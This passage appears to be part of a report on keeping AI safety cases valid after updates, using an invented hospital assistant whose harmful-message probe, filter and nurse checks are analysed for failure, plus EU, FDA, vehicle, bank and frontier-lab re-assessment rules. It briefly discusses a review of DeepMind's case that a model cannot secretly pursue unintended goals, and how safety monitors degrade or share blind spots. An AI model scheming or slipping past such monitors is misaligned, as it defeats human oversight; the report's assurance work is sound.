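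*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date. Most approaches flag more items than a change affects. Fifteen find only the items that a change affects directly, without tracing its effects further up the argument. None handles a change in the assumptions about the operating environment, so an engineer has to check by hand everything that depends on such an assumption. Automated tracing is therefore better suited to updates than to ageing, which usually starts with a change in those assumptions. The review also found that engineers in industry still maintained safety cases entirely by hand. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes two more recent methods. Both still need existing written links between the system and its safety case, and one also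 needs people to weed out false alarms.

### Retrained models and repeated updates

Retraining is a difficult case because even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably. Under current practice, developers would have to repeat the whole safety assessment. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) suggests repeating only part of it. This idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to change the model, people assess which parts of the safety case are affected. For example, if the model has to recognise a new type of object, the developers must justify the new data and labels but may not have to justify the old data again.

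This is more convincing for evidence about data than for evidence about behaviour. Retraining does not make old labels less accurate, but earlier test results may no longer apply because the model's output passes through the retrained layers as well as the fixed ones. After retraining its adapter, the invented hospital could keep its records of how it selected past replies, but it should repeat the pharmacist's check and the probe test. Picardi and colleagues give examples of their approach but no trial of it, and they acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assessing a model that developers retrain in stages.

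Lee and colleagues offer a template for systems that change repeatedly, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The operator supports it by showing that:

- the update went through a formal change-control procedure;
- the new version is not significantly worse than the previous one, or than an alternative system, on safety tests;
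- safety measurements from live use remain within limits set in advance;
- someone has revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a series of small losses. Suppose the share of harmful messages that the invented hospital's probe catches falls by four percentage points after each of five updates. Each loss would be within the test's margin of error, but together they would lower the catch rate from 70% to 50%. The hospital should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally approved.

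Frequent updates also call for dividing the work between software and people. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that developers mark in advance the parts of the argument that await evidence or need monitoring, and start there after each update. Software then regenerates the evidence that is easy to produce, while people review complex or high-stakes claims. In the hospital example, a script could repeat the probe test overnight, but the trial would still require nurses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends working out, while a change is still under way, which evidence will need updating, because some of it may be difficult to obtain afterwards. For example, the hospital can compare old and new drafts side by side only if it has kept a copy of the old index.

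### How long a safety case stays valid

Change impact analysis begins only when somebody notices a change, so a safety case also needs an expiry date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it sooner.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers recommend asking how long such a case is supposed to remain valid, and why. DeepMind tests its models at regular intervals and sets its alert thresholds low enough to assume that, if one model stays below them, no model developed before the next test will reach a dangerous level. The reviewers point out that some of the abilities the case depends on the model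 lacking, such as awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to improve them. They conclude that the case should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

The invented hospital could apply this advice to the pharmacist's check. It might let the result stand for six months, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, and end it early in any of these situations:

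- Someone changes the model, adapter, prompt or data feed, or changes the index beyond the monthly rebuild.
- A monthly check of 200 drafts finds more than eight conflicts. At the 2% limit the pharmacist would expect four, and more than eight would turn up by chance only about one month in 50.
- A new guideline or a new group of patients raises questions that were not in the original sample.

Picardi and colleagues derive such conditions from the assumptions in the safety case. For example, developers who trained a speech recogniser only on adult voices should add a monitor that detects when the speaker may not be an adult. For the hospital, an equivalent assumption is that nurses spend as long on each draft as they did in the trial, which the log dashboard could measure. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses measurements from live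 operation to raise or lower a numerical confidence score for each claim. An operator could then see support for a claim weakening before the claim fails, although the paper notes that several of these measurements update infrequently.

### Dependencies that nobody wrote down

The main objection to tracing is that it finds only the dependencies someone has recorded. Kelly and McDermid accept that a safety argument contains only some dependencies. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, name undocumented dependencies as one of three main reasons safety cases are hard to maintain. They also consider it impossible to prove that a set of recorded dependencies is complete.

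The manifest for the invented hospital's probe test has this kind of gap. It lists the model, the adapter, the system prompt and the threshold, but omits the index because nobody thought clinical guidelines were relevant to detecting harmful requests. However, the connecting software puts the guideline passages into the same input as the patient's message, and the model's activations depend on the whole input. Shortening the index's passages from 400 words to 100 may therefore change the probe's scores. Following the four steps, the hospital would still mark the probe "still holds" and would not re-test it.

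Hazard analysis can uncover some of these links because it starts with the harm and works back to possible causes. The hospital's engineers would ask how a harmful request could get through. The probe might score it too low, so they would then list what could lower the score, including anything that alters the model's input. Jaradat and Bate apply a formal version of this method, a fault tree, to an aircraft's wheel brakes. The tree shows how combinations of smaller failures lead to a serious one. They calculate how much more often each part could fail before the whole system exceeded its limit, and record that tolerance with its assumptions, such as that the parts fail independently. A change within the tolerance needs no further work on the argument. They expect the technique to be less useful for software, whose failure rates are difficult to estimate, and it would be at least as hard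 to apply to a language model. Any hazard analysis also depends on somebody thinking of the right cause.

An inventory drawn from the running system depends less on imagination. Kelly and McDermid call for additional models to record dependencies that the safety argument leaves out. The hospital could log everything that goes into the language model for a sample of messages, and the log would show guideline passages and patient messages in the same input. It would not show dependencies that exist only in people's habits, such as if nurses had begun to trust the passages instead of opening the patient's record.

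The hospital can also look for dependencies by experiment. In a test copy of the assistant, the IT team could empty the index and rerun all the detector tests. If the probe's catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, the team would know the probe depends on the index, even if the manifest doesn't list that dependency. Changing each of the 12 components in turn would take 12 rounds of testing, and changing every possible pair would take another 66. As a simpler precaution, Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating some of the original tests even when the analysis finds no invalid evidence, because the argument itself may have gaps.

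Fault tests can also miss problems, because they reveal only effects that they can measure. A set of test messages with no questions about medication, for example, would not show the harm done by a missing warning. And a component may withstand one fault but not another. The probe might work with an empty index but fail when the passages become longer.

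## Calculating which components matter most and how often to test them

After listing the components a system relies on, reviewers still have to decide which to check first and how often. Reliability engineers base the order on how much worse the system becomes when a component fails, and the frequency on how long a failure is likely to go unnoticed. For a system as small as the hypothetical hospital assistant, both calculations can be done by hand.

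### Ranking components by what their failure would do

The standard measure for ranking components is risk achievement worth. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) introduced it in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report to the NRC, for deciding which parts of a plant most need maintenance. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define it as the system's risk with a component failed, divided by its current risk. A ratio of 1 means that losing the component would not change the system's risk.

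In a simplified version of the hospital assistant, the probe, the text filter and the nurse all check for the same harmful drafts, and any of them can stop one. The probe misses 10% of these drafts, the filter 20% and the nurse 30%. (These rates are invented for easy arithmetic and differ from the earlier ones.) If the misses are independent, the share of harmful drafts that reach a patient is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006, or six in 1,000. If a control fails completely, its miss rate becomes 1.

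| Failed component (invented example) | Share of harmful drafts that get through | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 1 |
| Probe | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 10 |
| Text filter | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 5 |
| Nurse | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | About 3.3 |
| Connecting software | 0.3 | 50 |

The connecting software ranks first even though it detects nothing. It acts on the flags from both automatic controls, so if it fails, the nurse is the only control left. An inventory that labelled components by purpose would probably list the probe and the filter under safety but the connecting software under ordinary IT.

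The NRC's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, published in the eCFR, is an optional rule for reactor owners that sorts equipment into four classes. One class is for parts that are not officially safety-related but perform a safety-significant function. Owners who adopt the rule must monitor these parts as well as the officially safety-related ones that matter most. They must also review changes to the plant at least once every two refuelling outages and update the classification where necessary.

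A higher ratio means that the hospital would lose more without the component, not that the component is in worse condition. The probe ranks above the nurse because it catches more. If the data team halved the probe's miss rate to 5%, its ratio would double to 20.

In a draft guideline from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, a component is a candidate for the safety-significant group if its ratio is above 2. The cut-off is 20 for the failure of several similar components from a shared cause. In NEI's worked example, a valve has a ratio of 1.7 by itself, but the shared failure of that valve and two others has a ratio of 54. A reviewer who looked only at single failures could therefore underrate all three.

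Every component in the hospital's table is above 2, so the cut-off wouldn't help the hospital choose between them. The cut-offs are also partly arbitrary. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC's chairman in a 2000 letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, that different applications used different values, and that nobody knew how the choice related to the frequency of core damage. It also warned that an incomplete risk model distorts the ratios. The hospital's data feed, for instance, has no ratio because the simplified example leaves it out.

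The ranking can also change when the estimates change. *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012) cites earlier research in which allowing for uncertain inputs noticeably changed the rankings. If the nurse missed 5% of harmful drafts instead of 30%, the nurse's ratio would rise to 20 and overtake the probe's. The connecting software's ratio would stay at 50 because it depends only on the miss rates of the two controls the software disables. Before an owner treats a component as unimportant, NEI similarly asks analysts to raise and lower the assumed rates of human error and shared failures to see whether the result holds.

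### When the controls miss the same messages

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* defines layers of protection as independent, but a hospital cannot assume that its own layers are. If the data team trained the probe on the same examples that the supplier used for the filter, both may miss the same unusual phrasing.

Suppose the filter misses every draft that the probe misses, plus some others. Their separate miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but now 10% of harmful drafts get past both, where independence would give 2%. After the nurse's check, 3% reach a patient, five times as many as before. The ratios change too:

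- The filter's falls from 5 to 1, because it no longer catches anything that the probe misses.
- The probe's falls from 10 to 2, because without it the filter still stops 80% of the drafts.
- The nurse's stays at about 3.3, which is now higher than the probe's.
- The connecting software's falls from 50 to 10 but is still the highest.

Testing each control separately would give the same three miss rates whether the controls fail independently or share a weakness. To tell the difference, the hospital has to run the same harmful messages through all the controls and count the drafts that get past every one. With 1,000 messages, about six drafts would get through if the controls failed independently, so 30 would be strong evidence that they share a weakness.

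The hospital can also measure the ratios directly. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) applies the measure to drone flights by removing one feature at a time from a risk model and recalculating the risk. The hospital could do the same in its test copy by switching off one control at a time, so it would not need to assume independence.

 

Risk achievement worth still leaves out how likely a component is to fail. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) proposes a measure that ranks the less reliable of two components higher when their failures would do equal damage. A simpler method is to multiply the extra risk from a component's failure by the share of time it is out of order. Losing the probe lets through an extra 5.4% of harmful drafts, and losing the connecting software lets through an extra 29.4%. If the probe is out of order 5%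 of the time and the software 0.5%, the probe adds more risk overall, because its failures let through an extra 0.27% of harmful drafts on average, compared with 0.15% for the software.

### How long a hidden failure lasts

Suppose a component works at the start, fails at a constant rate of λ times a year, and gives no sign of failure until the next test, τ years later. According to MathPages' *Average Product of Sawtooth Functions*, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). The chance rises from zero after each test and drops back to zero at the next, once someone has repaired any fault. The average over one interval is the share of time that the component spends in hidden failure:

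(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ)

When λτ is small, this is close to λτ/2, the form used in *Shock model*, a teaching page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. This is because an interval contains a failure with a probability of about λτ, and the failure begins, on average, halfway through.

A probe that fails once in ten years (λ = 0.1) and is tested yearly spends 4.8% of its time failed, and the short form gives 5%. If it fails once a year instead, the exact figure is 37% but the short form gives 50%, so the short form is suitable only when failures are rare compared with tests.

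Engineers developed these formulas for equipment that stands idle, such as rarely turned valves in a nuclear plant. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, prefer the average for safety functions that a plant needs less than once a year. The hospital uses its probe every week, but the formula still applies because normal use doesn't reveal the probe's failures.

### The cheapest interval between tests

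Frequent tests cost money, and infrequent ones leave failures in place for longer. If a test costs C and a year in hidden failure costs H, the yearly cost is approximately:

C/τ + Hλτ/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −C/τ² + Hλ/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

τ = √(2C/(λH))

NTNU's cost equation also includes repairs, which hardly affect the interval when failures are rare. In the equation, H is the cost of one harmful event multiplied by the number of times the component is needed each year.

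The hospital can use the ranking table to estimate H. If it receives 10 harmful messages a week, or 520 a year, a failed probe would let through harmful replies to an extra 5.4% of them, or about 28 a year. If each reply costs the hospital $5,000, H is about $140,000. With a $2,000 test and a failure rate of λ = 0.1, the cheapest test interval is about six months. The connecting software's failure would let through about 153 extra harmful replies a year, so its cheapest interval is about 12 weeks at the same test cost and failure rate.

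The square root makes the result fairly tolerant of errors. If the true failure rate is four times the estimate, the hospital will test half as often as it should, but the combined cost of tests and harm will be only about 25% above the minimum. The $5,000 figure is harder to defend, because a reply about a fatal dose could lead to a death.

### Testing by the calendar or after each update

So far the failures have come at a steady rate, whatever their cause. Now suppose ageing breaks the probe 0.1 times a year, and the hospital makes 12 updates a year at random times, each with a 5% chance of breaking it. The 5% is invented, although researchers have measured how often updates break some monitors.

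The updates add 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 failures a year, which brings the total rate to 0.7 a year. If the probe is tested once a year, the fraction of time it is failed is 1 − (1 − e^(−0.7))/0.7, or about 28%.

If the hospital instead tests the probe after every update, catches every failure and repairs it at once, only failures from ageing leave the probe broken for any length of time. These last until the next update, which is one month away on average. PTC's *Modeling Lambda Tau Events*, a software manual, calculates the fraction of time broken as the average time to repair divided by the sum of that time and the average time to failure. Here the probe works for an average of ten years and then stays broken for an average of one month, so it is broken about 0.8% of the time.

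Much of this improvement comes from testing 12 times as often. A test on a fixed day each month is a fairer comparison:

| Schedule (invented example) | Tests a year | Share of time failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 28% |
| Monthly | 12 | 2.9% |
| After every update | About 12 | 0.8% |

Timing tests to follow updates cuts the time in failure by about 70% for the same number of tests, but it isn't always the cheapest choice. At $2,000 a test, testing after every update costs about $25,000 a year, including the remaining harm, while testing every ten weeks costs about $19,000. If a script cuts the price to $200 a test, testing after every update costs about $3,600 a year and the best calendar schedule costs about $6,300. Automating the test therefore matters as much as choosing what triggers it.

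The update schedule also depends on updates continuing. If the hospital made only one update a year, ageing alone would leave the probe failed about 9% of the time. Adding a test every three months would reduce this to about 1%.

### Unknown rates, imperfect tests and unannounced updates

A new system offers little evidence about its failure rate. Suppose the hospital has tested the probe repeatedly for six months and found no failures. Even if the true rate were six a year, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in that time. The rate may also change, since a new method of attack can suddenly defeat the probe. The hospital also has to decide what counts as failure, because the formulas allow only two states, working and failed, while a probe's catch rate can decline gradually.

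A test may not cover some kinds of failure, may introduce a defect, or may examine the wrong component, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The common assumption that a system is as good as new after maintenance, described in PTC's *Failure with Periodic Inspection*, can therefore be wrong. Repeating the same incomplete test leaves the same kinds of failure undetected. If the hospital's test after each update cannot detect a fifth of failures, and only a fuller yearly review finds them, the share of time the probe spends in failure rises from 0.8% to about 7%.

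If each repair took a week, 0.7 failures a year would add about 1.3 percentage points to the share of time the assistant runs with a fault, unless the hospital switched it off during repairs.

A single update can also break several controls. When either of two identical controls is enough, NTNU gives the average chance that both have failed as (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2, where β is the share of failures that affect both. With λ = 0.1, a yearly test and β = 0.1, separate failures that overlap contribute 0.33% and shared failures contribute 0.5%. Adding a second control of the same kind would therefore protect the hospital much less than the separate failure rates imply.

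Unannounced updates weaken a schedule that depends on knowing when updates happen. If suppliers make three of the 12 updates without telling the hospital, any damage stays hidden until the next announced update. The hidden failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.25 a year, the number of tests falls to nine, and the probe is in a failed state about 2.7% of the time, more than three times the original figure. A calendar test limits how long such a failure can last, if the test can detect it.

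## Laws and company policies on which changes require re-assessment

An operator that sets its own test schedule can also relax it. Laws and published company policies limit this freedom by requiring a new assessment after specified changes. They differ on which changes count and whether the assessment must also cover the guardrails, data pipelines and people around the model.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

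The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as recruitment and education. Before releasing such a system, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even if the same organisation continues to use the system.

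Article 3(23) of the Act defines the term, and Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, separates the definition into its parts. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and if it also has one of two effects:

- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements;
- it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

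The definition is not entirely clear about how certain the effect on compliance must be. It covers a change that affects compliance, but the Act's explanatory preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 128*, refers to a change that *may* affect it, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On the narrower reading, a provider could test an update, find that nothing important had changed, and skip a new assessment, while on the wider reading a plausible risk would be enough to require one.

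A change can count as a substantial modification even if the model stays the same, because the definition applies to the whole system. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list changes at four levels: the model itself; tools, data sources and system prompts; safeguards such as filters, guardrails and safety thresholds; and arrangements for human oversight. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) compile a similar list from the Act's articles and annexes, and add software libraries and the instructions given to users. Both lists are scholars' readings of the law. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification.

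Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Schnurr leaves two other cases open, because whether they are substantial depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. In the first, the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen, which changes who gets interviews without changing any code or training data. In the second, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version that is noticeably more accurate.

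Providers can therefore avoid repeated assessments mainly by planning changes in advance. Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so the exception may not cover the invented hospital assistant, which changes only when the data team retrains it. The hospital could still rely on the definition of a substantial change, which excludes any change planned for in the initial assessment.

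This gives providers what Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A provider that describes many future changes in its first assessment can make them later without a new one, while a narrow first assessment leaves more of the work to whoever modifies the system afterwards. The changes must still stay within the risks that the provider originally assessed. A plan that said only "we will retrain the model from time to time" would not set a limit that anyone could check.

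The duty to re-assess can also move from one organisation to another. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. A hospital that bought an assistant and rebuilt its filters might therefore take over the supplier's legal duties without meaning to.

Schnurr refers to the EU's *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new conformity assessment doesn't have to redo tests or documents for aspects of the product that the modification didn't affect. To skip those tests or documents, a provider has to know which evidence depended on the changed component, and a well-kept safety case records this.

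The Act works less well for systems that depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients. The risk model's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. But the ward system was validated with the old estimates, so it may now raise alarms too late for some patients and too often for others. Neither system has had a substantial modification, and no vendor is clearly responsible for checking how the two work together.

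Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, describes draft Commission guidelines that would treat connected AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This might help, but the drafts concern which systems are high-risk and do not specify who must re-test the ward alarm.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly, after which the provider must comply in full. The exemption spares providers from rebuilding older systems at once, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements that might end it.

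The same regulation redefines a "safety component" as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. Lawmakers use the term to decide which systems are high-risk, but the definition is close to the nuclear scoping tests, and an operator could also use it to decide which parts of its own system to review.

### Changes that a medical regulator approves in advance

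The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes together with the device itself. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with the pass marks for each test.
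3. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the unchanged one, and weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol and the tests succeed. For any other change, the manufacturer must still decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply again if it could. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

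The plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer lists. These can include changes to a data pipeline or an alert threshold, but the FDA will not add one that the manufacturer forgot. The impact assessment offers some protection because it must consider how a change to the AI function affects the rest of the device, including its other software.

In the trade-press article *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, Bradley suggests that laboratories copy the idea even where the FDA does not require it. They would define in advance which events start a review, including retraining, new data sources, drift beyond a set limit, a move to different hardware and any vendor update. Hardware changes are easy to overlook because the IT department usually handles them, but a new processor or software library can alter a model's numerical results. Like Kelly and McDermid, Bradley recommends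 recording who made each decision not to re-test and why.

### Vehicle software and bank models

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates in cars, vans, lorries and buses in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer must run a software update management system, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify which other systems in the vehicle depend on the updated one. It must also check whether the update affects any system that an authority approved before the vehicle went on sale, such as the brakes or steering. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which may extend the existing approval or require a new one.

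The regulation defines software as data as well as instructions, so new model weights or a new alarm threshold would count. It also requires the manufacturer to record whether an update adds or alters functions compared with the vehicle as first registered, so a series of small updates cannot completely hide a large change if the manufacturer keeps the record honestly. The rule does not cover drivers, except for duties to inform them about updates.

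In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance to banks, known as SR 11-7, that described a model as three linked parts: the inputs, the calculation, and the reports that turn its results into something a manager can use. They expected banks to have people independent of the model's developers validate all three. Banks were to validate a model again after a material change, and each bank defined "material" in its own policy, which examiners could criticize. Banks were also to review every model at least once a year, even if nothing had changed, so the review also covered changes that nobody had declared.

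### General-purpose models

Developers of large general-purpose models follow different rules, which focus on severe risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In the European Union, many have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. It requires developers to write a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has become materially weaker.

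The Code gives several examples of what might weaken it. Further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use may have made the model more capable. Customers may have started building the model into different kinds of products. A serious incident or near miss may have happened, or researchers may have found that the original tests were misleading. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

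A change to a guardrail can require a new report under these rules, because the justification normally depends on the safeguards as well as the model. A weaker filter could undermine that justification even if the model's abilities stayed the same.

The developer is the first to judge whether an update needs re-assessment, so it matters who in the company decides. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the part of the Code that requires developers to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. Separating these responsibilities could keep the team that wants to release an update from deciding alone that it is too small to assess.

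Companies also publish their own policies and revise them often. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. Its two measures of this were a fourfold increase in effective computing power and the accumulation of six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective computing power combines the computing used in training with improvements in method.

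OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered new frontier models and significant changes in how people could use an existing one. Allowing customers to fine-tune a model, or releasing its weights, could require new work if the company's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applied. The framework also covered incremental updates that produced an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.

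These last two triggers share a weakness. A developer can find out that an update has unexpectedly increased a model's capability only by testing it, so the developer has to do some testing before deciding whether to assess the model.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | What triggers re-assessment | Who decides | What is re-assessed | Beyond the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider, with an outside assessor for some systems | The system's compliance; tests of unaffected aspects can stand | Yes: data, safeguards, thresholds and human oversight |
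| FDA change control plan | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has accepted | The changed device; for planned changes, whatever the protocol lists | Yes, if the plan lists it |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved vehicle system | The manufacturer, then the approval authority | The affected approvals | Yes: all vehicle software and its dependencies |
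| US bank guidance (2011) | A material change, or the passing of a year | The bank's independent validators, subject to examiners | Inputs, calculation and reports | Yes, including input data and reports |
| EU Code of Practice | A materially weaker case for accepting the risks; six months for the most capable models | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | Severe risks and the measures against them | Yes, where the case relies on safeguards |
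| Anthropic (2024) | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | Mainly the model |
| OpenAI (2025) | A new frontier model, a significant change in access, or an unexpected gain in capability | OpenAI | Capabilities and safeguards | Yes, safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A new frontier model, or a later version with material gains | Google DeepMind | Severe risks | Mainly the model |

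The organisation that wants to make a change usually makes the first decision about whether it needs review. The FDA's plan limits that discretion most, because the regulator has seen the criteria for passing beforehand. The AI Act limits it least, because providers of most AI systems for the purposes it lists carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside assessor. They therefore decide both whether they have to repeat the assessment and whether they have passed.

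A model developer's assessment is also a poor substitute for an operator's own. If the invented hospital's supplier re-assesses whether its language model can help with cyberattacks, the hospital gains no evidence about whether drafts conflict with patients' allergies.

### A new adapter for the hospital assistant

Suppose the invented hospital replaces its adapter in 2029 with one fine-tuned on another year of past replies, the assistant counts as a medical device, and the hospital is legally its provider. Before release, a pharmacist checks 1,000 drafts and finds 9 that conflict with the patient's record, compared with 12 at the original approval. But the new adapter also changes the activations that the probe reads, so the probe now catches only 52 of 100 harmful messages in the test set, down from 70.

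Under the EU AI Act, the hospital first checks whether it planned the change. Its technical documentation allows a new adapter each year if at most 2% of drafts conflict with the record and the probe catches at least 65% of harmful messages. The new adapter meets the first condition but not the second, so it is not the change that the hospital planned. The hospital then checks whether the change affects compliance. It probably does, because the hospital's approval depended on withholding drafts for most harmful requests, and a catch rate of 52% in a sample of 100 is too low to show that the probe catches most of them. If the hospital released the adapter in this state, it would need a new conformity assessment.

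The result depends heavily on what the documentation contains. If the hospital had set a condition for draft quality but none for the probe, the new adapter would have passed as an improvement. The hospital might then have regarded the change as planned, even though one of its main safeguards had become much weaker.

A change in intended purpose can require a new assessment regardless of the test results. Suppose the new adapter had learned from pharmacists' replies as well as nurses', and the hospital now wanted it to propose dose changes. The original assessment didn't cover that medical use, so the hospital would need a new assessment even if every detector worked as before.

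Suppose the hospital is in the United States and the FDA has accepted a plan with the same two pass marks. The new adapter fails the protocol, so the hospital cannot release it under the plan. The hospital keeps using the old adapter while the data team retrains the probe to fit the new one. The retrained probe catches 71 of 100 harmful messages.

If the plan lists retraining the probe, the hospital can then release both the adapter and the repaired probe once the remaining tests succeed. If it lists only the adapter, the repaired probe is a separate, unplanned change to a safeguard. The hospital would have to judge whether this change could significantly affect safety, and perhaps submit a new application, even though the probe now performs slightly better than it did at approval. A plan for changing one component should therefore include repairs to the components that depend on it, and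 so should the European documentation.

### Permitted changes that mislead users

An update to a system can satisfy all these rules and still cause trouble for its users. Ferrario and Hatherley call the problem update opacity, a term from Hatherley's earlier work. It arises when an expert user cannot work out why a system gives a different output than its previous version did for the same input. Users learn from experience when to trust a system and when to check it, and an update can make this experience misleading without anyone telling them.

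The main example is an invented system for stroke patients. It reads brain scans and clinical data, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or waiting and looking again. After eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' scanners changes the images. The supplier retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update stays within the limits of the original assessment. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch between on-site treatment and transfer more often than before.

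Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update relies on the system's recommendation to wait. The patient, who should have gone to the specialist centre, gets worse. In the review that follows, the supplier can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system's behaviour had changed.

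Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a permitted change only when it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They reject notifying users of every update, because the important notices would be buried, and stopping updates altogether, because the system would gradually stop fitting its surroundings. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner on the screen where they make the decision, warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Managers and auditors would receive fuller records.

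The argument that legal permission and safe use are different matters is persuasive, since the AI Act defines a substantial modification in terms of compliance and purpose. It is less clear how well such banners work. The paper reports no trial of them and recommends testing whether they improve users' judgement. A doctor who has 30 seconds to decide may ignore a banner, or may start to distrust recommendations that are still correct.

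The invented hospital assistant could mislead its nurses in a similar way. Suppose they have learned that its advice about children's doses is often wrong but its advice about adults' doses is nearly always right, so they check the first carefully and skim the second. If a new adapter halves the errors for children and doubles them for adults, the overall error rate may fall while more errors reach patients, because the nurses still skim the advice about adults.

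### Small changes that add up

Deciding which changes are large enough to report requires a measurement. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a system's condition at time *t* as a list of measurements **m**(*t*), such as accuracy and the effectiveness of human oversight. A function Δ gives the distance between two such lists. If the operator first deployed the system at time *t*₀ and released an update at time *t*ᵢ, it tells users about the update when

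Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε

where ε is a limit chosen for the setting. The simplest distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements.

Importantly, the rule compares each update with the version first deployed (*t*₀), not with the previous version. Suppose the invented hospital sets ε at 0.10 and tracks both the probe's catch rate and the share of drafts that tell the patient to book an appointment.

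| Version (invented example) | Catch rate | Drafts advising an appointment | Distance from previous version | Distance from first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
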